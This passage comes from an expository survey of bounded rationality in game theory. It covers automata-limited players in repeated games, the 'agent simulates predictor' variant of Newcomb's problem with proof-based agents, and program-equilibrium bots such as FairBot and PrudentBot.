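The proof divides the game into blocks of *n* rounds. At the start of a block, the opponent's automaton is in one of its *Q* states, and that state contains everything it has retained about earlier rounds. Because the coin tosses were independent, an automaton that starts the block from any given state has a probability of 1/2 of winning each round. By a standard bound on sums of random steps, the chance that the matcher's average over the block falls below −*ε* is then at most *e*^(−*ε*²*n*/2). The chance that this happens for at least one of the *Q* states is at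 most *Q* times this bound.

If *Q* is a polynomial in *n*, the product goes to zero for every *ε*, because the exponential shrinks faster than *Q* grows. So with high probability, no starting state allows a substantial win, including whatever state the opponent has reached after seeing the sequence a million times.

For example, if the matcher has 1,000 states and the opponent has a million, then with *ε* = 0.2 the product is about 0.002, so the matcher loses at most about 0.2 per round on average. If the matcher has 10,000 states and the opponent has 100 million, the bound falls to about 0.07.

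The theorem covers every case in which the logarithm of *Q* becomes negligible compared with *n*. Neyman's guessing method needs that logarithm to exceed 0.69*n*, where 0.69 is approximately the natural logarithm of 2, the number of moves. He left open what happens between these limits. He also found a small benefit for a player whose automaton is larger than the opponent's by somewhat more than a logarithmic factor. That player doesn't need to randomize, because a single well-chosen sequence guarantees an average payoff close to 0 against every automaton of the smaller size.

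These results assume that the players use randomness only to choose their automata. If an automaton could toss a coin in every round, one state would be enough to guarantee 0 against any opponent, so size wouldn't matter. Neyman calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games trivial in that case.

Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player who remembers only the last *n* rounds is also safe, in the limit, against an opponent who remembers polynomially more rounds. In Neyman's version of the proof, the player again follows a random repeating sequence, which can be much longer than *n*. The last *n* moves almost always occur at only one place in the sequence, so the player can use them to work out where to continue.

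Limiting a player's recall is different from limiting its number of states, because an automaton can retain an old fact while forgetting recent ones. Ben-Porath gives the example of a strategy that never forgives a defection in the first round but forgives later ones. It needs three states, but a player that remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds cannot play it.

### The tyranny of the weak

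In matching pennies, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player who replies optimally always hurts the opponent. An optimal reply need not hurt the opponent in games where the players' interests partly coincide. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a player limited to finite automata against an opponent with no limits.

An automaton is connected if the right sequence of opposing moves can take it from any state to any other. When the weak player is restricted to connected automata, the strong player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other strategy against every such automaton. The strong player experiments until it has learned how the automaton works, then steers it into the cycle that gives the strong player the highest average payoff and stays there. The experiments may lower the strong player's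 payoff at first, but they take a finite number of rounds and so don't affect its long-run average.

The weak player can exploit this by choosing an automaton to which the best reply is a concession. Take the game of chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or go straight. Let the payoffs be as follows, with the weak player's number first:

| | Strong player: swerve | Strong player: straight |
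|---|---|---|
| Weak player: swerve | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Weak player: straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The weak player's strategy is a one-state automaton that always goes straight. The strong player tries both moves, finds that nothing it does changes the automaton's behavior, and swerves from then on, because swerving gives it 1 and going straight gives it 0. The weak player averages 4 and the strong player averages 1. If the strong player had instead been a driver who always goes straight and can't learn, the weak player would have done best to swerve, averaging 1 while the other driver averaged 4.

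The weak player can also use threats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, mutual cooperation earns each player 2. Suppose the weak player uses a five-state automaton that cooperates twice, defects once, and repeats this cycle as long as the strong player keeps cooperating. If the strong player defects, the automaton defects until the strong player has cooperated twice in a row, then restarts the cycle. A strong player who always cooperates earns 2, 2 and 0, an average of 1.33. The best alternative is to cooperate once, defect once and then cooperate twice to end the punishment, which earns 2, 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1.25. The strong player therefore always cooperates, and the weak player averages 2.33.

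The weak player's advantage comes from committing first. If it could replace its automaton during the game of chicken, the strong player could keep going straight until the weak player gave in, since a crash is the worst outcome for both. A strong player who could visibly commit first would have the same advantage, because always going straight needs an automaton with only one state. Strength is a handicap here only because everyone knows that the strong player will adapt to whatever strategy it faces. The same effect appears in Newcomb-like problems when an agent can work out its predictor's forecast.

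### Automata that hold a grudge

The strong player's dominant strategy depends on being able to undo its experiments. The grim automaton isn't connected, because once it starts defecting, it never stops. A strong player who defects once to see what happens therefore loses the opponent's cooperation forever.

One automaton might cooperate forever if its opponent's first move is C and defect forever if it is D, while another does the reverse. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call such strategies vengeful. The strong player has to make its first move before it can learn which automaton it faces, so no strategy is best against both. Fortnow and Whang allow a grace period in which the strong player can make mistakes while learning, and require only that its strategy do at least as well as every other strategy that makes the same moves during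 that period. With this weaker requirement, Gilboa and Samet's result extends to all finite automata.

In zero-sum games, a vengeful strategy doesn't protect the weak player. Gilboa and Samet show that an unlimited player can hold any finite automaton, connected or not, to its pure-strategy security level, which is −1 in matching pennies. The strong player can list all finite automata and predict each move with the first one that fits the history so far. Every wrong prediction rules out at least one automaton, and the right one is on the list, so there are only finitely many wrong predictions. A vengeful automaton can change its later moves, but once the strong player predicts correctly, it can win whether the automaton plays heads or tails. The random sequence from Ben-Porath's proof doesn't help either, because an unlimited opponent can remember it.

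Learning can take a very long time when the opponent can withhold rewards. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until the other player happens to play a secret sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. With 41 states, the secret can be 40 moves long. Whatever method the strong player uses, some secret of this length will take more than a trillion rounds to find. Those rounds don't affect the long-run average payoff, but they would matter in a game of realistic length.

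In matching pennies, by contrast, Fortnow and Whang give a polynomial-time strategy that beats every finite automaton after a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size. The strong player only needs to find a cycle in which it keeps winning, and each loss gives it information that helps it do so without exploring the whole automaton.

### Opponents limited to polynomial time

Finite automata are very weak computers, so Fortnow and Whang also consider opponents that run programs whose computing time before each move is at most polynomial in the number of rounds played. In matching pennies, the strong player can still win by working through a list of all such programs. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they construct a polynomial-time opponent to which no program can reply well. The payoffs in their version are 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one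 player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

The opponent divides the game into phases, each about as long as all the earlier ones together. In each phase it tests one program on one earlier round by running it on the history before that round. If the program stops after exactly the number of steps set for that phase and outputs the move the strong player made in that round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Otherwise it cooperates. It always has time for the test because tests with many steps come late in the game.

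A strong player who follows any program will fail infinitely many of these tests, because its own program comes up again and again with the right number of steps. It earns at most 4 per round before a failed test and 1 per round during the phase that follows, so its average repeatedly falls to 2.5 or lower. To earn an average of 4, it would have to make a different move from the tested program's in every round that will be tested. It would then need to know whether each program eventually stops, which Turing proved no program can determine in general. A weak opponent can thus defeat a much faster player by checking that player's moves long afterwards.

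### The work of choosing a strategy

These models limit how complex a player's strategy can be, but not how much work the player can do to choose it. Ben-Porath makes this distinction explicit and suggests imagining players with unlimited abilities who have to act through limited devices. Rubinstein points out that choosing a machine can be harder than choosing a strategy in the ordinary game, because the player also has to consider the machine's size. Players also cannot change machines during the game. If they could do so every round, a machine with one state would always be enough, and all the complexity would move into the decision about which machine to use next.

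Gilboa and Samet's weak player gains its advantage with a simple strategy, but may need to reason as well as the strong player to find it. In chicken, the automaton that always goes straight is as simple as an automaton can be, but whoever chose it had to foresee that the strong player would learn its behavior and then swerve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, the designer also had to compare the strong player's possible replies and make the punishment just long enough.

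## 2011–2015: agents that compute more than their predictor

In the repeated game of chicken, the strong player did badly because it learned what its opponent would do and adapted. The same thing can happen in a single round of Newcomb's problem if the agent has enough computation to work out the predictor's forecast. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described this case in April 2010, distilling it from Prisoner's Dilemma examples that the computer engineer Wei Dai and others had been discussing. Vladimir Slepnev published it with a formal model in 2011, and the problem became known as "agent simulates predictor".

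### Drescher's problem

Drescher's predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't run a copy of it, so it relies on a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions and how much it can compute. The agent can simulate the predictor step by step.

The agent treats whatever forecast the simulation shows as a settled fact. The usual argument for two-boxing then applies, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000 if the opaque box is full or $1,000 if it is empty.

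The predictor can follow this argument without simulating anything, because it only needs to know that the agent will learn the forecast and take both boxes whatever it says. So it forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent without enough computing power to simulate the predictor couldn't have treated the forecast as settled, and might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

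The predictor is right in this problem, although some readers complained that it has to be both right and wrong. The simulation shows a forecast of two-boxing, and the agent takes two boxes. If the agent makes a mistake, it is in holding the forecast fixed while comparing its options, even though the predictor based that forecast on how the agent compares them.

In Scriven's story, the avoider won if she finished the predictor's calculation. Drescher's agent also finishes the calculation, but it wants to win money rather than surprise the predictor, and knowing the forecast gives it a reason to do what the predictor expects.

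The problem also differs from versions in which the predictor simulates the agent. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a person who knows that the predictor is simulating her thoughts. For all she can tell, she is the simulated participant, and if she is, her choice causes the money to go into the real box. Drescher's agent has no such reason to take one box, because nobody is simulating it.

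### An agent that acts on proofs

Drescher's argument is informal, and turning it into a theorem requires an exact description of the agent. The usual choice is a program based on updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT evaluates an option by asking what would follow if the agent's own algorithm produced it, including any effects on other parties who reason about that algorithm. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a version that does this by searching for proofs:

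1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Starting with the best outcome, go through the available options. For each one, check whether PA proves "if this program outputs this option, the result is this outcome".
3. Output the first option for which there is such a proof.
4. If there is no such proof for any outcome, output a fixed default.

Such a program can exploit the fact that others predict it. In one of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, a blackmailer has the agent's source code and can release a computer virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The best outcome for the agent is to lose nothing, which is impossible if it pays. But PA proves that if the program outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees this and doesn't release the virus, so the program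 refuses.

Acting on proofs of this form has a known danger. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so a proof that a program will not choose an option also gives a proof that choosing it would lead to any outcome. Soares and Fallenstein imagine applying the algorithm to a program that always outputs "Low", where "High" is worth 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that this program never outputs "Med", and hence that outputting "Med" would yield 3. The algorithm may then recommend "Med".

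An agent that applies the algorithm to itself avoids this trap. If it found a proof that it wouldn't take some option, it would also find a proof that the option leads to the best outcome, and it would take the option. PA would then have proved something false, so if PA is sound, the agent never finds such a proof.

### LaVictoire's lemma

In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire used agents of this kind to study Newcomb's problem when one side has stronger axioms and the other has more computation. The side with stronger axioms works in ZFC, a set theory strong enough for nearly all ordinary mathematics, but can search only proofs of up to *N* symbols, for some large *N*. The other side works in PA and can search all proofs. ZFC proves that PA is sound, because it can define the set of natural numbers and show that PA's axioms are true of it.

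LaVictoire's lemma connects what a program does with what PA can prove about it. Let P be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that P stops within some limit. "Short" means about log *N* symbols, roughly what it takes to write down the number *N*. Then ZFC also has a short proof of the following statement:

> P outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that P outputs 1.

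The right-to-left direction follows from PA's soundness, which ZFC proves. The left-to-right direction holds because P stops after finitely many steps, and writing out those steps gives a PA proof of its output, as with the million-step program described earlier.

The PA proof may be enormous, since each line has to describe the contents of the machine's memory. But ZFC can prove that such a proof exists without producing it, using a general argument about programs that stop. Similarly, a search through every proof of up to *N* symbols takes far more than *N* steps, but ZFC's proof that the search stops remains short, because a limit such as 2^*N* is hardly longer to write than *N* itself.

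### When the agent has the stronger axioms

In the "agent trusts predictor" arrangement, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols and the predictor searches all PA proofs. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent looks for a proof that some choice leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and makes the first choice for which it finds one. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

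For large enough *N*, the agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000:

1. The agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, which means that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box.
2. ZFC therefore has short proofs that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and that taking both leads to $1,000.
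3. The agent starts by looking for a proof that some choice leads to $1,001,000. If it found one, it would make that choice, and ZFC could prove this by writing out the agent's run. ZFC would then prove that the agent gets $1,001,000, although by line 2 it also proves that the agent gets one of the other two amounts. So if ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no such proof.
4. The agent next looks for a proof that some choice leads to $1,000,000. The argument of line 3 rules out a proof that taking both boxes does. The proof about taking one box exists by line 2, and it needs only about log *N* symbols, so it fits within the agent's limit when *N* is large. The agent takes one box.
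5. The agent's run is finite, so PA proves that it takes one box. The predictor finds the proof and fills the opaque box.

The agent can't repeat the predictor's search, which goes far beyond the agent's own limit. But it can prove that the search will end in a correct forecast, because its axioms imply that PA is sound.

### When the predictor has the stronger axioms

LaVictoire then swaps the two proof systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols, and the agent searches all PA proofs. This is "agent simulates predictor". The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000:

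1. The predictor's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the predictor. ZFC has a short proof that PA proves whatever the predictor in fact does.
2. Suppose the opaque box is full. Then PA proves that it is full, and hence that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. PA doesn't prove that taking one box leads to that amount. If it did, the agent could act on the proof, take one box and get $1,000,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent takes both boxes.
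3. Suppose the opaque box is empty. Then PA proves that it is empty, and hence that taking both boxes leads to $1,000. PA's soundness again rules out proofs that would lead the agent to do anything else. The agent takes both boxes.
4. Lines 1 to 3 show that the agent takes both boxes in either case. They rely on PA's soundness and a few general facts, so the whole argument fits into a short ZFC proof. The predictor finds it and leaves the opaque box empty.

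Lines 2 and 3 repeat the usual argument for two-boxing. Here the argument is also a short description of the agent's behavior, and the predictor uses it to make the forecast.

| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols | All PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs of up to *N* symbols |
| Stronger axioms | Agent | Predictor |
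| More computation | Predictor | Agent |
| Agent's choice | One box | Both boxes |
| Agent's payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

When the agent trusts the predictor, the predictor's search through PA always ends, because a proof about the agent exists and the predictor eventually reaches it. When the agent simulates the predictor, the agent must establish that PA has no proof, of any length, of certain statements before it can move on to a lower payoff. No computer could do this by searching, because an ordinary search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. The agent therefore needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines in a single step whether a given program will ever stop. A finite version of the result replaces the unlimited search with one whose limit is far above the other side's.

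Slepnev's 2011 model was already finite. The agent and the predictor both search proofs up to a limit, and the agent's limit is much higher. To compensate, the predictor has an additional axiom that the agent's proof system is consistent. With this axiom, the predictor can prove in a few lines that the agent won't find contradictory proofs about its payoffs. Without it, the predictor would probably need something like brute force, which its limit doesn't allow. LaVictoire agreed that the swapped arrangement is very similar to Slepnev's model.

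Stronger axioms don't guarantee a forecast in every environment, though. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers predictors higher up the consistency tower and proof-based agents whose searches have no length limit. Even with its additional true axioms, PA+100 cannot always forecast an agent that reasons in PA.

### Does the agent have reason to distrust the predictor?

When the agent simulates the predictor, the agent's axioms don't establish that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent. As far as the agent can tell, ZFC might prove false statements about the agent, so one could argue that the agent is right to ignore the predictor's skill and take both boxes.

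LaVictoire still found the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 and can't prove that it would yield $1,000,000. An agent that merely lacked information about the predictor should be unable to prove anything about the payoff from taking one box, or should be able to prove contradictory things about it. This agent instead reaches a definite answer without accounting for the different forecast that the predictor would have made for an agent disposed to take one box.

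The agent can be given the missing axiom about the predictor only if the predictor has no such axiom about the agent. Suppose the agent's system and the predictor's system each prove that the other is consistent. If the agent's system were inconsistent, the predictor's system could prove that it was. Since the predictor's system also proves the opposite, it would be inconsistent too. The agent's system can reproduce this argument, so it proves that if the predictor's system is consistent, its own is as well. Since it also proves that the predictor's system is consistent, it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it must be inconsistent. The same reasoning applies to the predictor's system.

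The agent wouldn't gain from the axiom anyway. As long as it can still run the predictor's search to the end, it learns what is in the opaque box and takes both boxes. The predictor leaves the box empty if it can prove this, and LaVictoire's rule has it do the same if it can no longer prove anything about the agent. Either way the agent gets $1,000. This suggests that distrust is not the main cause of the loss. Even an agent with stronger axioms and more computation than its predictor would lose this way.

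An agent of any size can still get the $1,000,000 by taking one box without looking for proofs. A predictor with a short proof limit can easily prove what such an agent will do, so it fills the box. Vladimir Nesov suggested that a powerful agent could decide quickly, using a small part of its resources, so that the predictor has a chance to follow its reasoning. His idea anticipates later proposals for choosing a policy early, but he had no general way to formalize it. Others thought the agent might prove that relying on long proofs leads to only $1,000, and then confine itself to short ones. But the algorithm must act on any suitable proof it finds.

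### The same results with oracles

The finite proofs require a lot of bookkeeping about proof lengths. LaVictoire removed this in *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, using an idea from Jessica Taylor. The new version shows that the two results also hold when neither side has a limit on proof length, but the agent still loses when it simulates its predictor.

The construction uses Π₁ statements, which have the form "every number has this property", where a finite calculation can check the property for any given number. Examples are the consistency of PA and the statement that a given program never stops. LaVictoire defines PA+Π₁ as PA with every true Π₁ statement added as an axiom. For any program that runs forever, a reasoner with these axioms can prove that it does, as if the reasoner could consult a halting oracle while writing its proofs. PA+Π₁ isn't a formal system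 in the ordinary sense, because no mechanical procedure can decide which statements are among its axioms.

One side now works in ZFC with a halting oracle, and the other works in PA+Π₁ with a stronger, second-level oracle. Each side can use its oracle to determine whether its own theory proves a given sentence. The side with the weaker theory of sets and numbers again has greater deductive power.

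The lemma takes a new form. Let φ be any statement built from Π₁ statements with "and", "or" and "not". Then ZFC proves:

> φ holds if and only if PA+Π₁ proves φ.

If PA+Π₁ proves φ, then φ is true, because ZFC proves that all the axioms of PA+Π₁ are true of the natural numbers. Conversely, φ can be written as a disjunction of conjunctions of Π₁ statements and negated Π₁ statements. If φ is true, at least one of these conjunctions is true. Its Π₁ statements are then true, so they are axioms of PA+Π₁. Each of its negated Π₁ statements means that some number lacks a checkable property, which PA+Π₁ can prove by checking such a number. PA+Π₁ therefore proves the whole conjunction, which implies φ.

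The lemma covers the behavior of the party that works in ZFC, because that party's output depends on the answers to finitely many questions of the form "does ZFC prove this?", and "ZFC does not prove this" is a Π₁ statement. The earlier arguments therefore still apply. An agent with ZFC and a halting oracle proves that the predictor with the second-level oracle will forecast it correctly, so it takes one box. If the predictor instead has ZFC and the halting oracle, and the agent has the second-level oracle, the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

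Both results assume that ZFC is consistent and give the parties devices that nobody could build. ZFC is much stronger than the argument needs. LaVictoire notes that PA plus a reflection principle for PA could replace it. That system is one step up the soundness tower, except that its reflection principle also covers statements about an arbitrary number. One would also have to show that this weaker system proves the soundness of PA+Π₁.

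### The number-naming game

Predictive power can also hurt an agent that faces an ordinary person. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The agent can fully simulate the human, but the human can't simulate the agent.

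The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so she can safely write 9. She does, and the agent writes 1. She gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

Simulating the human shows that she writes 9, so the agent's algorithm can prove that she does. The algorithm first searches for a proof that some number earns it $10, then $9, and so on down. Every number above 1 earns nothing when the human writes 9, so these searches fail until it reaches $1, where it finds a proof that writing 1 earns $1.

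The human's best choice is 9 rather than 10. If she wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write the 0 she needs. Her strategy also depends on the other player's ability to predict her. If two people who can't predict each other both write 9, neither gets anything.

Soares and Fallenstein call the outcome uncomfortable, and say that the human's inability to predict the agent almost gives her an "epistemic high ground". She couldn't have found out what the agent would write by simulating it, but she could work it out by reasoning correctly about its algorithm in general terms, which in effect let her move first.

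The agent would do better if it were known to write 5 no matter what it foresaw, because a human who knew this would write 5 too. The proof-based algorithm still yields to a 9, because it compares the payoffs of different numbers only after the human's number is provable. It is difficult to write down an algorithm that recognizes this problem and refuses to be the kind of agent that yields, as one might expect a sufficiently intelligent agent to do.

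Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 work. Wei Dai replies in the online discussion *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* that he couldn't find the game in that work and believes he came up with it first. He also believes that Drescher distilled "agent simulates predictor" from this game, which was meant to capture something about real bargaining.

### Is the problem fair?

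Chris Leong started that discussion by asking whether a decision theory should have to do well on Drescher's problem at all. No decision theory can do well on every problem, because someone could always design a problem that rewards only agents who pick an option because it comes first in the alphabet. The paper that introduced functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, argues that Newcomb's problem is not unfair in this way, since the payoff depends only on the agent's decision, which the predictor forecasts, and not on how the agent reaches it. Leong accepts this defense for Newcomb's problem but doubts that it extends to Drescher's, where the predictor can forecast only agents with simple enough algorithms.

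LaVictoire's model supports part of this worry. Suppose two agents both take one box when facing a predictor limited to short ZFC proofs. The first follows a simple fixed rule, so the predictor proves what it will do and fills the box. The second decides through a calculation that the predictor can't follow or summarize, so the predictor finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing, although they made the same decision.

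Wei Dai thinks a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and this problem captures an aspect of bargaining. He sees little use in defining a class of fair problems that excludes it, except to justify not solving it. Leong replies that real situations can be unfair, and that losing out through greater predictive power is just part of dealing with other agents. He points out that in some games, becoming too rational gives the other players a reason to eliminate you.

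They also disagreed about whether a decision theory could solve Drescher's problem without doing worse elsewhere. Leong suspected it couldn't. Wei Dai answered that if one theory does well on problems like Drescher's and another does well on the rest, an agent could combine them by working out which kind of problem it faces and then applying the right theory. Leong said he had since drafted something similar. The agent has to be careful about how it identifies the problem, however. If it simulates the predictor, it learns the forecast before it has chosen a theory, and a weak predictor may be unable to follow the calculation that leads to the choice.

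Another participant had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. The three turned out to be basically equivalent. He agreed with Leong that Drescher's problem doesn't seem fair in spirit and doesn't fit any of these classes, but he hadn't been able to define a fair class for programs without oracles.

Another reply makes the problem look fair by repeating it over many rounds. In each round both parties have much more computation than before, so they can simulate all the earlier rounds. The predictor learns from those rounds to forecast the agent's next choice. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the predictor eventually learns it, however complicated the agent's code is. The payoffs then depend only on the policy, and an agent that regularly takes one box starts to find the opaque box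 full.

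## 2013–2022: cooperation between agents with different proof systems or proof budgets

Extra reasoning strength hurt the agent in Drescher's problem, but it usually does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code. Programs can cooperate there even if one has much stronger axioms or a much larger limit on proof length than the other. Cooperation fails when one program can't prove what the other will do.

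The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, and Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are in program equilibrium because if one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1 instead of 2.

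Tennenholtz also proved that programs like CliqueBot can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates this theorem. But these equilibria are fragile, because adding a comment to one copy of the code makes two CliqueBots defect against each other.

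### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. In an unpublished draft, Vladimir Slepnev worked out how FairBot plays against itself, and Barasz and colleagues published the proof. If PA is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent does too.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to predict, because each seems to wait for the other to commit, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them either answered wrongly or gave an invalid argument.

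The proof doesn't require them to have the same code. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two versions in different programming languages. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the statement "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Each of these lines is a theorem of PA:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. Each program cooperates if PA proves that the other does.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
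3. □(A and B) → (A and B). This combines lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B. This follows from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed. The pair is also stable because a player who switches to a program that defects loses FairBot's cooperation, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes in its own derivation.

Two FairBots cooperate, though mutual defection might seem just as consistent, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Reversing this requirement reverses the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) defines a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two CUPODs defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves exchanged. This happens even though CUPOD looks more generous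 than FairBot, since it cooperates by default and never defects against an opponent that cooperates.

### Different axioms

Two FairBots can also cooperate if they search for proofs in different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues give a sufficient condition: Löb's theorem applies to some base system S, both programs' systems prove everything that S proves, and S can prove that they do.

This is enough because the argument still works when □ means "provable in S". A proof of B in S is also a proof in FairBot₁'s system, so FairBot₁ cooperates if such a proof exists, and S can prove this implication. The same is true of FairBot₂ and A. Line 1 of the argument is therefore a theorem of S, and the other lines follow as before. The proof uses only axioms that the two programs share.

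The proof systems may even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot searches for proofs in PA+1, which adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. The other searches in PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two FairBots cooperate because both systems extend PA.

The false axiom does leave the second FairBot open to exploitation by other opponents. Suppose its opponent cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction:

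1. The FairBot's system has the axiom that PA proves a contradiction.
2. It therefore proves that the opponent cooperates.
3. The FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
4. PA is in fact consistent, so the opponent defects. The FairBot gets 0 and the opponent gets 3.

A FairBot that searches PA or PA+1 defects against this opponent, because a sound system can't prove that the opponent cooperates. FairBot's safety against every opponent depends on its proof system being sound, and the second FairBot's system is consistent but unsound.

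Consistency is enough, however, against any opponent that halts. The opponent in the example bases its move on whether PA has a proof of a contradiction of any length, which no finite search can rule out. If it instead checks every proof of up to a billion symbols, finds no contradiction and defects, PA can prove that it defects by listing the steps of the computation. A consistent system that contains PA can't also prove that the opponent cooperates, so even the FairBot with the false axiom defects. The false axiom can make FairBot cooperate with a defector only when the opponent's move depends on an unbounded search.

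### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated to make its host much sicker but didn't, and note that people don't feel obliged to repay the virus by infecting their friends.

A program can't correct this mistake if it looks only for proofs about how the opponent moves against it. If the program provably cooperates with FairBot, PA proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as PA proves that CooperateBot does. These proofs don't distinguish the two opponents, so the program has to treat them alike. To tell them apart, it must consider how they would treat a third program.

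PrudentBot does this by checking how its opponent would play against DefectBot. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the check because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can't prove that FairBot does this, because proving that no such proof exists would mean proving PA's own consistency, which PA can't do. PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and FairBot passes the check.

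PA can verify this PA+1 proof, so PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if there is a PA proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot. The converse follows from FairBot's code, so the two programs cooperate by Löb's theorem. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason.

If PrudentBot used PA+1 for both searches, two copies would defect against each other. Each copy would defect against DefectBot because PA+1 has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but only PA+2 could establish that no such proof exists. Neither copy's search could therefore confirm that the other defects against DefectBot. The search about DefectBot has to use a stronger system than the search about PrudentBot itself.

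A system higher than PA+1 lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents, still without being exploitable. Take a FairBot that searches PA+1 instead of PA. It too defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which is an axiom of PA+2. The table shows what happens when PrudentBot keeps PA for the search about itself and changes the system for the search about DefectBot:

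| System for the search about DefectBot | Against a FairBot that searches PA | Against a copy of itself | Against a FairBot that searches PA+1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| PA+1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both defect |
| PA+2 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

The FairBot with stronger axioms does worse against the ordinary PrudentBot than the FairBot with weaker axioms does. Its additional axiom prevents PrudentBot from proving how it behaves, even though the axiom doesn't make it less cooperative.

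### WaitFairBot

No finite level of the consistency tower is enough for every opponent. For each whole number *K*, Barasz and colleagues define a program, WaitFairBot_*K*, that cooperates if PA+*K* is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with WaitFairBot_*K*.

PA+*K* is consistent, so the consistency condition never changes what WaitFairBot_*K* does, but it does make its cooperation harder to prove. Any proof that WaitFairBot_*K* cooperates also proves that PA+*K* is consistent, which can't be proved in PA+*K* itself. A FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+*n* therefore cooperates with WaitFairBot_*K* when *K* is less than *n*, and otherwise both defect.

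The limit applies to a large class of programs, which Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves against it and against simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't, because it reacts to the text of its opponent's code. Barasz and colleagues sketch a proof that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_*K* once *K* is large enough. Each such agent therefore has finite predictive power, even though it can find proofs of any length.

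Stronger axioms wouldn't make any program the best against every opponent. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe a program called TrollBot that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### Different proof budgets

A real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch studied a FairBot*ₖ* that considers only proofs of up to about *k* symbols and defects if it finds none. The earlier argument no longer applies directly, because Löb's theorem places no limit on the length of the proof. Critch therefore proved a bounded version:

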